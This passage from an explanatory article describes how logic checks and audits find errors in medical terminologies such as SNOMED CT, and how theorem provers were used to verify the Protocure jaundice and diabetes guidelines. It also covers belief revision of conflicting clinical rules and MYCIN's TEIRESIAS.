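Experts cannot always settle such cases by looking up the correct definition. Brown and colleagues list seven meanings of "abdomen", some of which include the pelvis. They revised SNOMED CT to separate the main ones and used the reasoner to see how each change affected diseases and procedures. After the first changes came out, an imaging expert noted that they did not fit radiology, where a scan of the abdomen usually covers the full thickness of the body but not the pelvis. The team then added another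 set of concepts for scans.

### What a wrong link does to a record search

Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, measured how such errors affect searches of the records of about 7 million US patients. They tested 407 is-a links that experts had judged to be missing and 48 that a physician had judged to be wrong, all in the US edition of September 2023. These are some of their examples:

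| Search | Error in the is-a links | Patients found | Patients found after correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arthritis of the knee | Osteoarthritis of the knee is missing | 47,552 | 660,907 |
| Peptic ulcer without bleeding or perforation | Gastric ulcer of the same kind is missing | 24,122 | 100,349 |
| Inflammatory disorder of the breast | Inflammatory breast cancer is missing | 60,238 | 60,272 |
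| Finding of the trachea | Findings of the trachea and bronchi are wrongly included | 155,451 | 51,197 |
| Rectal fistula | Anorectal fistula is wrongly included | 4,580 | 2,767 |

A search for arthritis of the knee found only 7 percent of the patients it should have, and an alert for that diagnosis would miss the same patients. But 16 of the 48 wrong links had no measurable effect, because no patient had any of the diagnoses involved. Hao and colleagues found that both kinds of error have a statistically significant effect. That result is weak by itself and less informative than the individual counts, since a missing link can only reduce the share of relevant patients that a search finds.

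Even the counts can mislead, because they come from correcting one link at a time. Three of the errors concern encephalopathy, a disorder of the whole brain:

- "Toxic metabolic encephalopathy" should fall under "toxic encephalopathy" but does not.
- "Toxic encephalopathy" wrongly falls under "toxic metabolic encephalopathy".
- "Metabolic encephalopathy" wrongly falls under "toxic metabolic encephalopathy".

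A search for toxic encephalopathy finds 67,908 patients. Adding the missing link and correcting the third error, an incorrect link, would add just 148. Adding the missing link alone would raise the total to 192,904, which makes the original search appear to find only 35 percent of patients, but most of the extra patients are included only because of the incorrect link. With that link removed, "toxic metabolic encephalopathy" covers 68,056 patients, including all 67,908 from the original search.

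Adding the missing link without removing the second error would make toxic encephalopathy and toxic metabolic encephalopathy subtypes of each other. The reasoner would then treat them as the same disorder, and the terminology would still pass a consistency check.

### Declaring that two things never overlap

Disjointness statements can expose some of these errors. Suppose an author adds that nothing is both a kidney structure and perirenal tissue:

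KidneyStructure ⊓ PerirenalTissue ⊑ ⊥

The symbol ⊥ stands for a concept with no members. Any perirenal tissue must be a kidney structure under statement 3 of the abscess example, but the new statement rules that out. Together, the two statements imply that there is no perirenal tissue.

The terminology as a whole is still consistent, because a world without perirenal tissue is a model of it. Reasoners therefore also check whether each concept could have any members. Here the reasoner would report that nothing can be perirenal tissue or a perirenal abscess, so an author would know where to look. *The Distributive, Graded Lattice of EL Concept Descriptions and its Neighborhood Relation* (2019) notes that reasoning in EL with ⊥ still takes only polynomial time, so the extra computation remains manageable as the terminology grows.

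Declaring which concepts are disjoint mainly takes expert work, because 378,000 concepts form about 71 billion pairs that might or might not overlap. Authors can save most of this effort by declaring broad concepts disjoint, since every concept below one is then disjoint from every concept below the other. *SNOMED CT standard ontology based on the ontology for general medical science* presents a version of SNOMED CT with added rules, in which one statement makes fifteen top-level branches mutually exclusive, including procedures, organisms and clinical findings. With that statement, a logic check would catch a procedure filed under organisms, but it would catch none of the wrong links described above, because each of them joins two concepts in the same branch.

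Catching those errors takes more detailed statements, written by someone who knows the anatomy. The developers of Uberon, an anatomical terminology for many animal species, wrote 410 statements that two concepts are disjoint and 751 that two structures share no parts. According to *Uberon, an integrative multi-species anatomy ontology*, many of the statements about the nervous system helped fix errors. Adding disjointness statements would not have revealed the missing link for osteoarthritis of the knee, because a missing link doesn't create a contradiction.

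A wrong disjointness statement can also exclude real cases. Uberon's developers declare that no structure is part of both the central and peripheral nervous systems, but note that some structures, such as bundles of nerve fibers, overlap both. If they had ruled out any overlap, the ontology would imply that those bundles cannot exist. An author might also think it safe to declare toxic and metabolic encephalopathy disjoint. If toxic metabolic encephalopathy were then classified under both, the reasoner would infer that nobody can have it, although doctors diagnose it.

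When a reasoner reports an impossible concept, someone still has to find the false statement. Schulz and colleagues give four statements that each sound right: mammals are multicellular, humans are mammals, a zygote (a fertilized egg) is a single cell, and a human zygote is human. If nothing can be both single-celled and multicellular, these statements together imply that there are no human zygotes. Software can list the statements that lead to a conclusion. In *Enumerating Justifications using Resolution*, Kazakov and Skočovský computed every minimal set of statements that implies each direct is-a link in SNOMED CT, in about an hour and a half.

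The smallest repair to a terminology can delete a true statement. *Towards semantic interoperability* describes an algorithm that looked for the fewest statements to remove from a merged collection of biomedical terminologies so that no concept was impossible. It found two. Removing the first repaired 599 concepts, and removing the second repaired 37. The second was "every molecular entity is a material entity", which is true on any ordinary reading.

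### Audits that look for missing and wrong links

Because consistency checks find so little, most audits look for other signs of error. Some programs compare concept names. For example, if "phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein" is not under "phlebitis of the tibial vein", a link is probably missing. Hao and colleagues report that one of their earlier methods proposed 3,228 missing links in the March 2022 edition. A physician checked a random sample of 100 and confirmed 89. If the sample was typical, about 2,900 of the proposals were right.

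SNOMED International repairs some of these gaps. Of 812 missing links that experts had confirmed in six studies of earlier editions, 368 were no longer missing in September 2023. SNOMED International's *SNOMED CT February 2026 International Edition* (2026) reports new definitions for otitis media (inflammation of the middle ear) and its subtypes, partly so that the reasoner classifies them correctly.

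Researchers now also use language models to find missing links. One team trained eight models for this task, including versions of BERT and Llama 3, and proposed a link only if all eight agreed. Requiring agreement should reduce false alarms, but models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, so experts still need to check the proposals.

Other recent checks cover material that users and member countries add. Users can combine SNOMED CT codes into their own expressions, and in 2008 Schulz and colleagues noted that this let them give "severe asthma" the severity "mild". *A Validation Tool (VaPCE) for Postcoordinated SNOMED CT Expressions* describes a program that looks for errors in such expressions and suggests corrections. When its developers tried it on expressions from a company's medical questionnaires, they sent 18 back to the company for correction.

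Lee and colleagues audited 58 concepts for computed tomography (CT) scans in the May 2025 Canadian extension. One author examined every name and relationship by hand and found at least one potential problem in 38 of the 58 concepts. No outside expert confirmed the problems. When all three authors independently classified ten of the problems, they fully agreed on six.

The audit listed no outright false statements. The most common problem, a wrong label for whether the definition was complete, affected 28 concepts. Several of these had complete definitions but were still labeled primitive, which keeps the reasoner from placing other concepts under them. In another case, the definition of a scan of the chest, abdomen, pelvis and neck with contrast medium, a substance that makes tissues easier to see, mentioned the contrast medium for only one of the four regions, and the concept fell under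 "CT of abdomen, pelvis and spine" instead of the more specific concept "with contrast". An alert for patients allergic to contrast medium would miss this scan if it relied on the more specific concept.

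## Newborn jaundice and diabetes: treatment guidelines checked by theorem provers

A knowledge base can be free of contradictions and gaps and still not do what doctors need. A treatment guideline has a purpose, such as lowering a newborn's bilirubin or returning a diabetic patient's blood glucose to normal. Once that purpose is written in logic, a theorem prover can search for a proof that following the guideline achieves it. This is a stricter test than consistency, because the goal has to be true in every model of the statements.

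A guideline alone rarely entails anything about a patient's health, because it consists of instructions, and the instruction "give drug A" doesn't describe what A does. A proof about health therefore needs a background theory, a set of formalized statements about the disease and its treatment that are assumed to be true.

Protocure, a research project funded by the European Union in the 2000s, used theorem provers to check two published guidelines, one from the American Academy of Pediatrics on jaundice in newborns and one from the Dutch College of General Practitioners on type 2 diabetes. Only the diabetes proofs depended on a background theory.

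### From ten pages of text to forty plans

Bilirubin, a breakdown product of red blood cells, builds up in many newborns and turns their skin yellow. This jaundice usually goes away without treatment, but very high bilirubin levels can permanently damage the brain. Doctors lower bilirubin with blue light (phototherapy), which changes it into forms the body can excrete more easily. In extreme cases they replace the baby's blood.

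The Academy's 1994 guideline for healthy newborns was ten pages long, including two tables and a flowchart. *Improving medical protocols by formal methods* (ten Teije, Marcos and colleagues, 2005) describes how the Protocure team first rewrote the guideline in Asbru, a language for treatment plans, and then translated the Asbru version into the logic of a theorem prover called KIV.

In Asbru, a guideline is a hierarchy of plans. A plan can have intentions, which are its goals, as well as conditions for starting, aborting and completing it. Its body lists actions or smaller plans. Slightly simplified, the plan for intensive phototherapy looks like this:

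| Part of the plan | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Intentions | Reach a normal bilirubin level. While the plan runs, lower bilirubin by at least 1 mg/dL within 4 to 6 hours. |
| Start only if | Bilirubin is in the range for intensive phototherapy, or normal phototherapy has failed. |
| Abort if | Bilirubin has left that range, or it is still in the range and has not fallen after 4 hours. |
| Body | The doctor prescribes intensive phototherapy. |

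The Asbru version of the whole guideline has about 40 plans and fills 18 pages even in a shortened notation. It is longer than the original because a program needs details that human readers supply themselves.

Working out these details revealed many problems before anyone had used the prover:

| Guideline | Ambiguous | Incomplete | Inconsistent | Redundant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jaundice | 1 | 10 | 6 | 0 |
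| Diabetes | 4 | 38 | 0 | 2 |

Almost four in five of the 61 problems involved missing information. For example, the jaundice guideline told doctors to watch for a "rapid" rise in bilirubin without defining "rapid". Ten Teije and colleagues call passages inconsistent if they can lead to different decisions for the same patient. In one case, the guideline applied only to healthy newborns, a group that excluded babies with jaundice in their first 24 hours, but it also recommended a blood test for those babies.

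People found these problems by reading closely, but programs can look for some kinds of problems in finished Asbru plans. Duftschmid and Miksch (2001) describe one such program in *Knowledge-based verification of clinical guidelines by detection of anomalies*. It treats the plans' conditions as a rule base and searches for the anomalies that Preece and colleagues had defined for expert systems, plus some that only occur in Asbru. They wanted "meaningful plans instead of totally correct plans". By "meaningful" they meant free of the listed anomalies, so a meaningful plan can still fail to achieve its goal.

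To prove statements about goals, the Protocure team turned each Asbru plan into a small program in KIV. They estimated that software could do up to 80 percent of this second translation. KIV runs the programs with symbols instead of a particular baby's values, so a single proof covers every baby the guideline could apply to. It does many proof steps automatically, and a human expert helps when it can't continue.

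### A goal the plan cannot miss

One of the first properties the team proved was the intention that bilirubin falls by at least 1 mg/dL within 4 to 6 hours. KIV found the proof automatically in more than a thousand steps. In plain words, it proved this statement:

*Between 4 and 6 hours after intensive phototherapy starts, bilirubin is at least 1 mg/dL lower than at the start, unless the plan is no longer active.*

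The proof would be valid even if the phototherapy lamp never worked on any baby. If every bulb had burned out, the baby's bilirubin would not fall, so the plan would abort after four hours. From then on, the property would hold because the plan would no longer be active. Ten Teije and colleagues call the property "easy" to prove, because one of the abort conditions enforces it.

The proof guarantees that no baby stays on this plan for hours after the treatment has visibly failed. A hospital would want that guarantee, but it depends on someone measuring bilirubin at the right time. In the Asbru version, the plan for obtaining new bilirubin values runs only every 12 to 24 hours, so the four-hour check needs an additional blood test.

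To prove that phototherapy itself lowers bilirubin, the team would have had to add that claim as an assumption. KIV could then have derived the goal from it, but only measurements in babies could show that the assumption was true.

The proof came after several failed attempts, which exposed mistakes in how the team had formalized the intention. The failures also showed that the meaning of intentions in Asbru was not yet precise enough.

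### A quality indicator that failed

The team also tested the guideline against criteria that a separate committee, MAJIC, had published for judging the care of babies with jaundice. One criterion, indicator 7, allowed no more than one blood test for bilirubin after phototherapy ends.

KIV could not prove that the guideline met this indicator. The first failed attempts revealed errors in the formalization, which the team corrected. In the end they proved that the indicator does not hold, and the proof produced a counterexample:

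1. A baby receives phototherapy, and the doctor stops it.
2. The doctor then observes the baby for more than 24 hours.
3. Meanwhile, the plan that asks for new bilirubin values does so twice.

The baby has had two tests, and the indicator allows one. From the counterexample, the team worked out three assumptions under which the indicator does hold:

- When phototherapy stops, bilirubin is normal.
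- Observation lasts less than 24 hours.
- After phototherapy and observation, bilirubin is still normal.

With these assumptions added, KIV completed the proof in thousands of steps. Medical experts reviewed the assumptions and concluded that they hold for most newborns.

This failed proof is more informative than the successful one about falling bilirubin because it identifies a group of babies for whom the guideline and the indicator conflict. The two came from different institutions, and the failed proof does not show which should change. Ten Teije and colleagues suggest that the guideline could list the exceptional cases, but they do not report that the Academy made this change.

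Later evidence favors changing the indicator. After phototherapy, bilirubin rises back to the treatment threshold in some babies, which doctors call a rebound. *Clinical Practice Guideline Revision*, the Academy's 2022 guideline by Kemper, Newman and colleagues, reports rebound rates from 4.6 percent to about 24 percent across studies. The third assumption fails for babies whose bilirubin rises again during or soon after observation, and a second blood test is most useful for them. The guideline now recommends two tests for some babies at higher risk, including those who needed phototherapy before they were 48 hours old. The first test comes 6 to 12 hours after phototherapy ends and the second on the following day, so a hospital that follows this advice violates indicator 7.

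### Three experts and a person-year

Three medical experts rated a selection of the problems found in the two guidelines. They considered most of those in the jaundice guideline not clinically serious, although one expert, who also helped develop guidelines, thought some were serious because they showed a lack of care. The experts rated about half of the problems in the diabetes guideline as not very serious and the rest as very serious, one of them extremely so. The paper's abstract gives a stronger impression because it states only that the experts judged the problems serious.

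All three experts thought the method improved on existing ways of checking guidelines. Their ratings are better evidence for formalizing guidelines than for theorem proving, because the problems in the table above were found while writing the Asbru plans. Nobody compared the method with a cheaper one, such as paying an editor to read the ten pages with the same care.

Formalizing and verifying the two guidelines took more than a person-year. Ten Teije and colleagues expected later projects to need less work, since theirs was the first of its kind and they had to develop some of the tools. But a team would still need a medical expert, someone who can write Asbru, and someone who can use KIV.

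### Diabetes: three conditions for a good treatment

A later Protocure study used fully automatic provers, which guideline developers might be able to run without a specialist. Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel (2008), in *Checking the quality of clinical guidelines using automated reasoning tools*, reduced the Dutch diabetes guideline to four steps and left out doses and time periods:

1. Diet.
2. If the patient's body-mass index is 27 or less, prescribe a sulfonylurea. Otherwise prescribe a biguanide.
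3. Combine a sulfonylurea and a biguanide. (If there are side effects, another drug can replace one of them.)
4. Prescribe insulin, with or without the oral drugs.

If a step fails, the doctor moves on to the next. In type 2 diabetes, the B cells of the pancreas gradually lose the ability to make insulin, the hormone that makes the body's tissues take up glucose. Sulfonylureas stimulate these cells to release more insulin. Biguanides, of which metformin is the best known, make the liver release less glucose.

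Hommersom and colleagues defined good treatment by three conditions. B is the background theory, T is a set of drugs, P is the facts about the patient, and N is the goal, here a normal glucose level. GT means that the patient takes the drugs in T from now on. ⊨ means "entails", ⊭ means "does not entail", and ⊥ is a contradiction.

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| M1 | B ∪ GT ∪ P ⊭ ⊥ | The treatment does not lead to a contradiction. |
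| M2 | B ∪ GT ∪ P ⊨ N | The goal follows. |
| M3 | No smaller set of drugs within T meets M1 and M2. | No drug is needless. |

M1 is the familiar consistency check. M2 would be worthless without it, because from an inconsistent background theory one could prove that any drug cures any patient.

Hommersom and colleagues wrote the background theory with the help of a physician. In plain words, its nine axioms are:

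| Axiom | Content |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Injected insulin makes the liver and other tissues, such as muscle and fat, take up more glucose. |
| 2 | When the liver takes up more glucose, it releases less. |
| 3 | A sulfonylurea makes the B cells secrete more insulin, unless they are exhausted. |
| 4 | A biguanide makes the liver release less glucose. |
| 5 | If B-cell capacity is below normal, the cells secrete more insulin and the body-mass index is 27 or less, high glucose becomes normal. |
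| 6 | If B-cell capacity is below normal, the liver releases less glucose and the body-mass index is above 27, high glucose becomes normal. |
| 7 | If the B cells are nearly exhausted but secrete more insulin, and either the liver releases less glucose or other tissues take up more, high glucose becomes normal. |
| 8 | If the B cells are exhausted, and the liver and other tissues take up more glucose, high glucose becomes normal or too low. |
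| 9 | Glucose is always exactly one of normal, too low and too high. |

### Proving step 3

Step 3 is for patients whose B cells are nearly exhausted. Suppose such a patient has high glucose and takes both a sulfonylurea and a biguanide. The proof of M2 is short:

1. The B cells are not completely exhausted, so the sulfonylurea makes them secrete more insulin (axiom 3).
2. The biguanide makes the liver release less glucose (axiom 4).
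3. Both requirements of axiom 7 are met, so glucose becomes normal.

Starting from the assumption that glucose does not stay normal, the prover Otter derived a contradiction in 62 steps. It needs more steps than a person because it breaks each inference into small pieces and keeps track of points in time. A companion program, mace-2, searched for models, and those it found had only two points in time. Otter and mace-2 are the predecessors of Prover9 and Mace4, which Ciabattoni and Rusnok used on CADIAG-2.

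For M3, mace-2 searched for models in which the patient takes only one of the two drugs, or neither, and glucose does not become normal. It found such a model in each case, so neither drug is redundant according to the theory.

This result shows only that the nine axioms do not guarantee success with one drug, and that may be because someone left out a fact. Hommersom and colleagues explain that insulin from B cells makes muscle and fat take up more glucose, but axiom 1 states this only for injected insulin. If we add the missing fact, a sulfonylurea alone makes the B cells secrete more insulin and, as a result, makes muscle and fat take up more glucose. Under axiom 7, these two effects are enough to make glucose normal without the biguanide, so step 3 fails M3.

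Presumably axiom 7 was meant to require some help beyond the patient's own insulin, but the formula does not. Adding a true statement to the axioms cannot invalidate a proof of M2, because whatever follows from nine axioms also follows from ten, but it can invalidate a result about M3, which depends on what does not follow from the axioms.

### The fault in step 4

Step 4 is for patients whose B cells are exhausted. One of its options combines insulin with the oral drugs. If a patient takes insulin, a sulfonylurea and a biguanide, axioms 1 and 8 imply that glucose becomes normal or too low. The theory does not rule out "too low", so M2 fails. Low glucose, or hypoglycemia, is a well-known danger of insulin treatment, but the guideline did not explicitly mention it.

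Deleting "or too low" from axiom 8 makes this option satisfy M2, but it then violates M3 because insulin alone has both effects that the axiom requires. The sulfonylurea is useless because exhausted B cells cannot respond to it.

The guideline's writers could defend part of it on the grounds that adding an oral drug can reduce insulin injections from two a day to one, which matters to patients. M3 covers the number of drugs but not the number of injections. Hommersom and colleagues acknowledge this and would accept insulin with a biguanide. They still object to the sulfonylurea, although the guideline apparently assumes that the B cells always remain somewhat active. Under that assumption, no patient in step 4 has completely exhausted B cells, so the dispute is about physiology.

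Some of the same researchers had earlier reached a different conclusion about this guideline. In *Combining Task Execution and Background Knowledge for the Verification of Medical Guidelines*, Hommersom, Groot and colleagues modeled all four steps as Asbru plans and used KIV to prove that every patient eventually reaches a normal glucose level. The proof covers each possible state of the B cells: patients with normal capacity succeed with diet, those with subnormal capacity with one drug, those with nearly exhausted cells with two drugs, and all others with insulin. It assumes that doctors eventually give up on a treatment that does not work.

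The KIV study found no fault in step 4, because it differed from the Otter study in two ways. Its version of axiom 8 stated that glucose would be normal and did not mention hypoglycemia. The study also ranked treatments by the number of injections first and the number of drugs second, which placed insulin with oral drugs above insulin alone. Both sets of proofs can be correct, since they start from different assumptions about what insulin does and what makes a treatment good.

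The KIV proof that patients never get a worse treatment than necessary also assumes that a patient's body-mass index does not change while the doctor follows the guideline. Without this assumption, a patient could cross the threshold of 27 between the doctor's decision and the first dose. But the guideline's first step is a diet, on which many patients will lose weight.

### How circular is the threshold of 27?

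Step 2 of the guideline and axioms 5 and 6 all divide patients at a body-mass index of 27. For a patient with an index of 25 and subnormal B cells, the guideline prescribes a sulfonylurea, which makes the cells secrete more insulin. Axiom 5, which covers indexes of 27 or less, then implies normal glucose. For a patient with an index of 30, the guideline prescribes a biguanide, and axiom 6, which covers indexes above 27, implies the same result.

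If we change 27 to 35 in both the guideline and the axioms, every proof still works. The proofs would also work if we reversed both the advice and the axioms, giving sulfonylureas to heavier patients and biguanides to lighter ones. So the proofs provide no evidence that 27 is the right threshold, or that weight should determine the choice of drug.

The proof would fail only if the guideline and the theory disagreed. Suppose the guideline's threshold were 30 and the theory's were still 27. A patient with an index of 28 would get a sulfonylurea, axiom 5 would not apply, and M2 would fail. This is a useful check if the two numbers come from independent sources. Hommersom and colleagues write that many standard physiology textbooks contain the knowledge in their theory. That is plausible for how insulin and the drugs work, but a boundary at exactly 27 looks more like a prescribing rule than a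 fact about the body.

The proof of step 3 has a milder form of the same problem, although it does not use the threshold. Axioms 3 and 4 describe what the drugs do, and researchers can test them without knowing the guideline. Axiom 7 includes the claim that these effects together produce normal glucose in patients with nearly exhausted B cells. That claim is also the main medical claim behind step 3, so a doctor who doubted step 3 would have the same reason to doubt axiom 7.

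The limits on sulfonylureas in axiom 3 and the danger of hypoglycemia in axiom 8, however, came from outside the guideline. Without these two axioms, the study could not have found the fault in step 4, which was its most useful result. Its least informative proof came from the two axioms that repeat the guideline.

The axioms also overstate how reliably drugs work. Under axiom 7, the combination in step 3 works for every patient with nearly exhausted B cells, but real drugs work for only some patients. Hommersom and colleagues note that they left out probabilities and that some logics could include them. But proving a goal such as "80 percent of patients reach normal glucose" would require an axiom containing a number from trials.

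### What replaced the two guidelines

The Academy issued a new jaundice guideline in 2004 and replaced it in 2022. The 2022 guideline no longer has two of the problems that the Protocure team found in the 1994 text. Kemper and colleagues define a rapid rise in bilirubin as at least 0.3 mg/dL per hour in the first 24 hours and at least 0.2 mg/dL per hour after that. Their guideline is also no longer limited to "healthy" newborns, so its advice to test babies with early jaundice does not conflict with its scope. They attribute the revision to new evidence and a wish to clarify the previous guideline, not to formal verification.

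Other changes affect what the team proved:

| | Formalized 1994 guideline or indicator | 2022 guideline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Goal of phototherapy | Normal bilirubin, with a fall of at least 1 mg/dL in 4 to 6 hours | Mainly to prevent a further rise that would require more intensive care |
| First test during phototherapy in hospital | Needed after 4 hours to decide whether to abort | Within 12 hours, depending on the baby's risk |
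| Tests after phototherapy | At most one (indicator 7) | Two for some babies at higher risk |

A doctor following the 2022 guideline may have no new bilirubin value after six hours, and so could not tell whether the old goal had been met. The committee also raised the bilirubin levels at which phototherapy starts, noting that these thresholds reflect expert opinion because there is no strong evidence on when the benefits outweigh the risks. One possible risk is a small increase in childhood epilepsy. The proofs about the 1994 guideline could not cover this risk, because the formalization did not describe any harm from phototherapy.

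The diabetes guideline changed sooner. The Dutch college published its second revision, *M01 NHG-Standaard Diabetes mellitus type 2* (2006), two years before the paper by Hommersom, Lucas and van Bommel appeared, so the text they had verified was already out of date. The college updated the sequence of drugs in 2018 and added a separate sequence in 2021 for patients at very high risk of heart disease and stroke (Barents, Bilo and colleagues, *NHG-Standaard Diabetes mellitus type 2*, 2021).

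These patients, unless they are frail, now start with an SGLT2 inhibitor, a drug that makes the kidneys excrete glucose. Metformin comes second and a GLP-1 agonist third, according to *Monitor Voorschrijven Huisartsen* (2024), a Dutch report on prescribing by general practitioners. For other patients, the practice sheet *Stappenplan Vitaal DM2 ZONDER zeer hoog risico* lists metformin first and then adds gliclazide, a sulfonylurea. It does not divide patients at a body-mass index of 27.

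The proved advice to start thinner patients on a sulfonylurea is therefore out of date. The combination in step 3 is still recommended, as metformin with gliclazide, but only for patients who are not at very high risk. Newer drugs have replaced it for the others.

The proofs are still valid. Otter proved that normal glucose follows if the nine axioms are true and the patient takes the drugs. Later trials changed the reasons for accepting the axioms and the goal. Serné, IJzerman and colleagues explain in *Belangrijke wijziging van behandelrichtlijn ‘Diabetes mellitus type 2’* that the new drugs protect the heart and kidneys, apparently independently of glucose control. The only goal in the proofs is normal glucose, so a drug that prevents heart attacks but lowers glucose no further than metformin would show no advantage there.

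Some of today's advice would fail a check against the old background theory. For example, a patient with a body-mass index of 25, subnormal B cells and no very high risk now starts with metformin. By axiom 4, the liver releases less glucose. But axiom 6 applies only to patients with an index above 27, and axiom 5 requires more insulin from the B cells. It therefore cannot be proved from the theory that glucose becomes normal, so the recommendation fails M2. A team that trusted the theory would conclude that the guideline needs repair, when the mistake is in axiom 6.

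Removing the threshold from axioms 5 and 6 would solve this problem. Metformin would then meet all three conditions for this patient, and so would the sulfonylurea from the 1999 guideline. The prover could show that metformin is preferable only if someone added another criterion, such as side effects or cost, and the relevant facts about both drugs.

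## How experts revise a rule set, and what logic can and cannot decide for them

If a team finds that today's metformin advice conflicts with the old diabetes theory, it can change either one, and the failed proof doesn't show which to change. Experts face the same kind of choice whenever a program reports a contradiction, and logic rules out fewer options than one might expect.

### Three rules and three repairs

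Suppose a children's clinic has these rules:

1. Amoxicillin is a penicillin.
2. Patients allergic to penicillin get no penicillin.
3. Patients with a middle-ear infection get amoxicillin.

The rules conflict when a nurse enters the record of Tom, who has an ear infection and a penicillin allergy. Rule 3 prescribes amoxicillin, which is a penicillin by rule 1, and rule 2 forbids giving him penicillin. Any two of the rules are compatible with his record, so the conflict set consists of all three.

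Deleting one rule is enough to restore consistency. A repair is minimal if no smaller part of it would also restore consistency, so there are three minimal repairs. In the table, Ann has an ear infection and no allergy.

| Deleted rule | Tom | Ann | What the clinic loses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | gets amoxicillin | gets amoxicillin | a true statement about the drug |
| 2 | gets amoxicillin | gets amoxicillin | the protection of allergic patients |
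| 3 | does not get amoxicillin | no advice | the treatment for ear infections |

All three repairs pass a consistency check, even though the first deletes the only statement nobody could dispute and results in Tom getting a drug that might kill him.

Preferring the repair with the fewest deletions can make matters worse. Suppose the clinic also has a rule 4, which gives amoxicillin to patients with strep throat, and a second allergic patient arrives with that infection. There are now two conflict sets, {1, 2, 3} and {1, 2, 4}, and a repair has to remove at least one rule from each. The minimal repairs are to delete rule 1, to delete rule 2, or to delete both 3 and 4. A program that minimizes deletions would delete either the true statement or the allergy rule, and would keep the two rules that lack an exception.

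The number of possible repairs also grows quickly with the number of inconsistencies. If each of CADIAG-1's 17 inconsistencies had involved three entries, and no two inconsistencies had shared an entry, there would have been 3^17 minimal repairs, or about 129 million.

A doctor would want to keep rule 3 and add "unless they are allergic to penicillin", a repair that is not in the table. The physicians in Vienna likewise replaced faulty entries with better ones instead of just deleting them.

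### What belief-revision theory requires

In 1985 Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published what became the standard theory of how a rational person should change beliefs on learning something new. The theory starts with a set of beliefs K, which includes everything that follows from them, and a new statement p. It sets six basic conditions for the revised beliefs:

- They include p.
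- They include everything that follows from them.
- They are consistent, unless p contradicts itself.
- They include nothing that does not follow from K and p together.
- If p is compatible with K, they keep all of K.
- They do not depend on how someone words p.

Let K be the clinic's three rules with their consequences, and let p be Tom's record. The rules contradict the record, so everything follows from the two together, and the fourth condition excludes nothing. The fifth does not apply. Any consistent set of beliefs therefore meets the conditions if it includes the record and everything that follows from the set. All three repairs meet them, and so does discarding every rule.

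To select one result, the theory needs a ranking of how reluctant the person is to give up each statement. If the clinic ranks rule 1 highest and rule 3 lowest, it gives up rule 3, and with the reverse ranking it gives up rule 1. Logic allows both orders, since its only restriction is that a statement may not rank above its own consequences. Someone who knows about drugs has to decide that a fact about amoxicillin should outrank a habit of prescribing it.

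The ranking also has to cover the rules' consequences. Rule 3 entails a weaker rule, "patients with an ear infection and no penicillin allergy get amoxicillin". If the clinic ranks this weaker rule high enough, it stays in the rule set when rule 3 is removed, which is the repair a doctor would want. But rule 3 also entails "patients with an ear infection who are not called Tom get amoxicillin". Logically, keeping that rule instead is just as good a repair, because it also restores consistency, but the contradiction returns with the next allergic child who has an ear infection.

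The condition that the revised beliefs include p is questionable in a hospital, where the new record may be the mistake.

*Consolidating Modal Knowledge Bases*, by Bouraoui, Lagniez and colleagues, describes several methods meant to avoid this choice. The simplest keeps only statements that take part in no conflict, so the clinic would lose all three rules. A more careful method considers every largest consistent subset of the rules and accepts only what follows from all of them. The clinic would then have no advice about amoxicillin for Tom, or for Ann, although her case was never in dispute. Designers can get more answers by considering only the preferred subsets, but they often define these by "a plausibility ordering over formulae", which again requires a ranking.

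### Asking the expert what should follow

Few doctors could rank thousands of statements, but most could say whether Tom should get amoxicillin. In *Efficient Sequential Model-Based Fault-Localization with Partial Diagnoses*, Shchekotykhin, Schmitz and Jannach use such answers to find faults in electronic circuits and in ontologies, which are formal knowledge bases like SNOMED CT. Their program computes some conflict sets and the minimal repairs for them. It then looks for a question to which some repairs imply "yes" and others "no". The answer eliminates one group, and the program continues until a single repair remains.

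The doctor at the clinic can narrow down the repairs by answering the question "Should Tom get amoxicillin?" Deleting rule 1 or rule 2 leaves rules that imply he should, while deleting rule 3 leaves rules that imply he should not. If the doctor answers "no", deleting rule 3 is the only repair left.

Suppose instead that a doctor misreads the record and answers "yes". The program rules out deleting rule 3 and asks whether amoxicillin is a penicillin. The doctor correctly says that it is, so the only repair left is to delete the allergy rule. Shchekotykhin and colleagues prove that their method always finds the true fault if every answer is correct.

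The questions save a lot of work. One circuit in a 2011 competition had 6,944 possible explanations for its behavior, even counting only those with at most five faulty parts. If each answer eliminated half of the explanations, 13 questions would be enough. But the method finds only the faulty statement, so after it identifies rule 3, the doctor still has to think of the exception for allergies.

### TEIRESIAS: from a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule

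Doctors often notice a wrong answer when the rules contain no contradiction at all. MYCIN, a Stanford expert system of the 1970s, identified the likely bacteria in serious infections and recommended antibiotics. Davis (1979), in *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, describes how the TEIRESIAS program helped an expert trace a wrong conclusion back through MYCIN's rules. His example concerns a patient with bacteria in the blood:

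1. MYCIN named *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas* as the likely causes. The expert replied that *Pseudomonas* was wrong and that *Klebsiella* and *Proteus* were missing.
2. TEIRESIAS displayed the rule behind *Pseudomonas*, Rule 184. It gave weak support to *Pseudomonas* for bacteria of a certain shape, staining and oxygen use, provided that MYCIN did not know which family they belonged to. The expert approved the rule but objected that MYCIN should have known the family, Enterobacteriaceae.
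3. TEIRESIAS displayed two rules that could have established this family. One was for infections acquired in a hospital and the other for meningitis in very young infants. The expert approved both and agreed that neither applied to this patient.
4. The only remaining explanation was a missing rule, and the expert typed one in. It concluded that the bacteria were Enterobacteriaceae if the patient had this kind of blood infection and the sample came from a normally sterile part of the body.

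TEIRESIAS also compared the new rule with similar ones. Rules that mentioned the infection and the source of the sample usually also mentioned where the bacteria had entered the body, so the program proposed a third condition, entry through the gut, which was true of this patient. The expert accepted it. When TEIRESIAS reran the case, all three errors were gone. MYCIN had now identified the family, so Rule 184 no longer applied, and another rule used the family to infer *Klebsiella* and *Proteus*.

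A program that could only delete rules would have made the wrong repair here. It could have removed *Pseudomonas* from the list by deleting Rule 184, but the expert considered that rule correct and knew that the problem was a missing rule.

The example is weaker as evidence that physicians can find real faults this way, because Davis created the fault himself by deleting a rule. The program's log also lists "Dr. Davis" as the author of the replacement rule, so the expert was apparently a computer scientist who already knew the answer.

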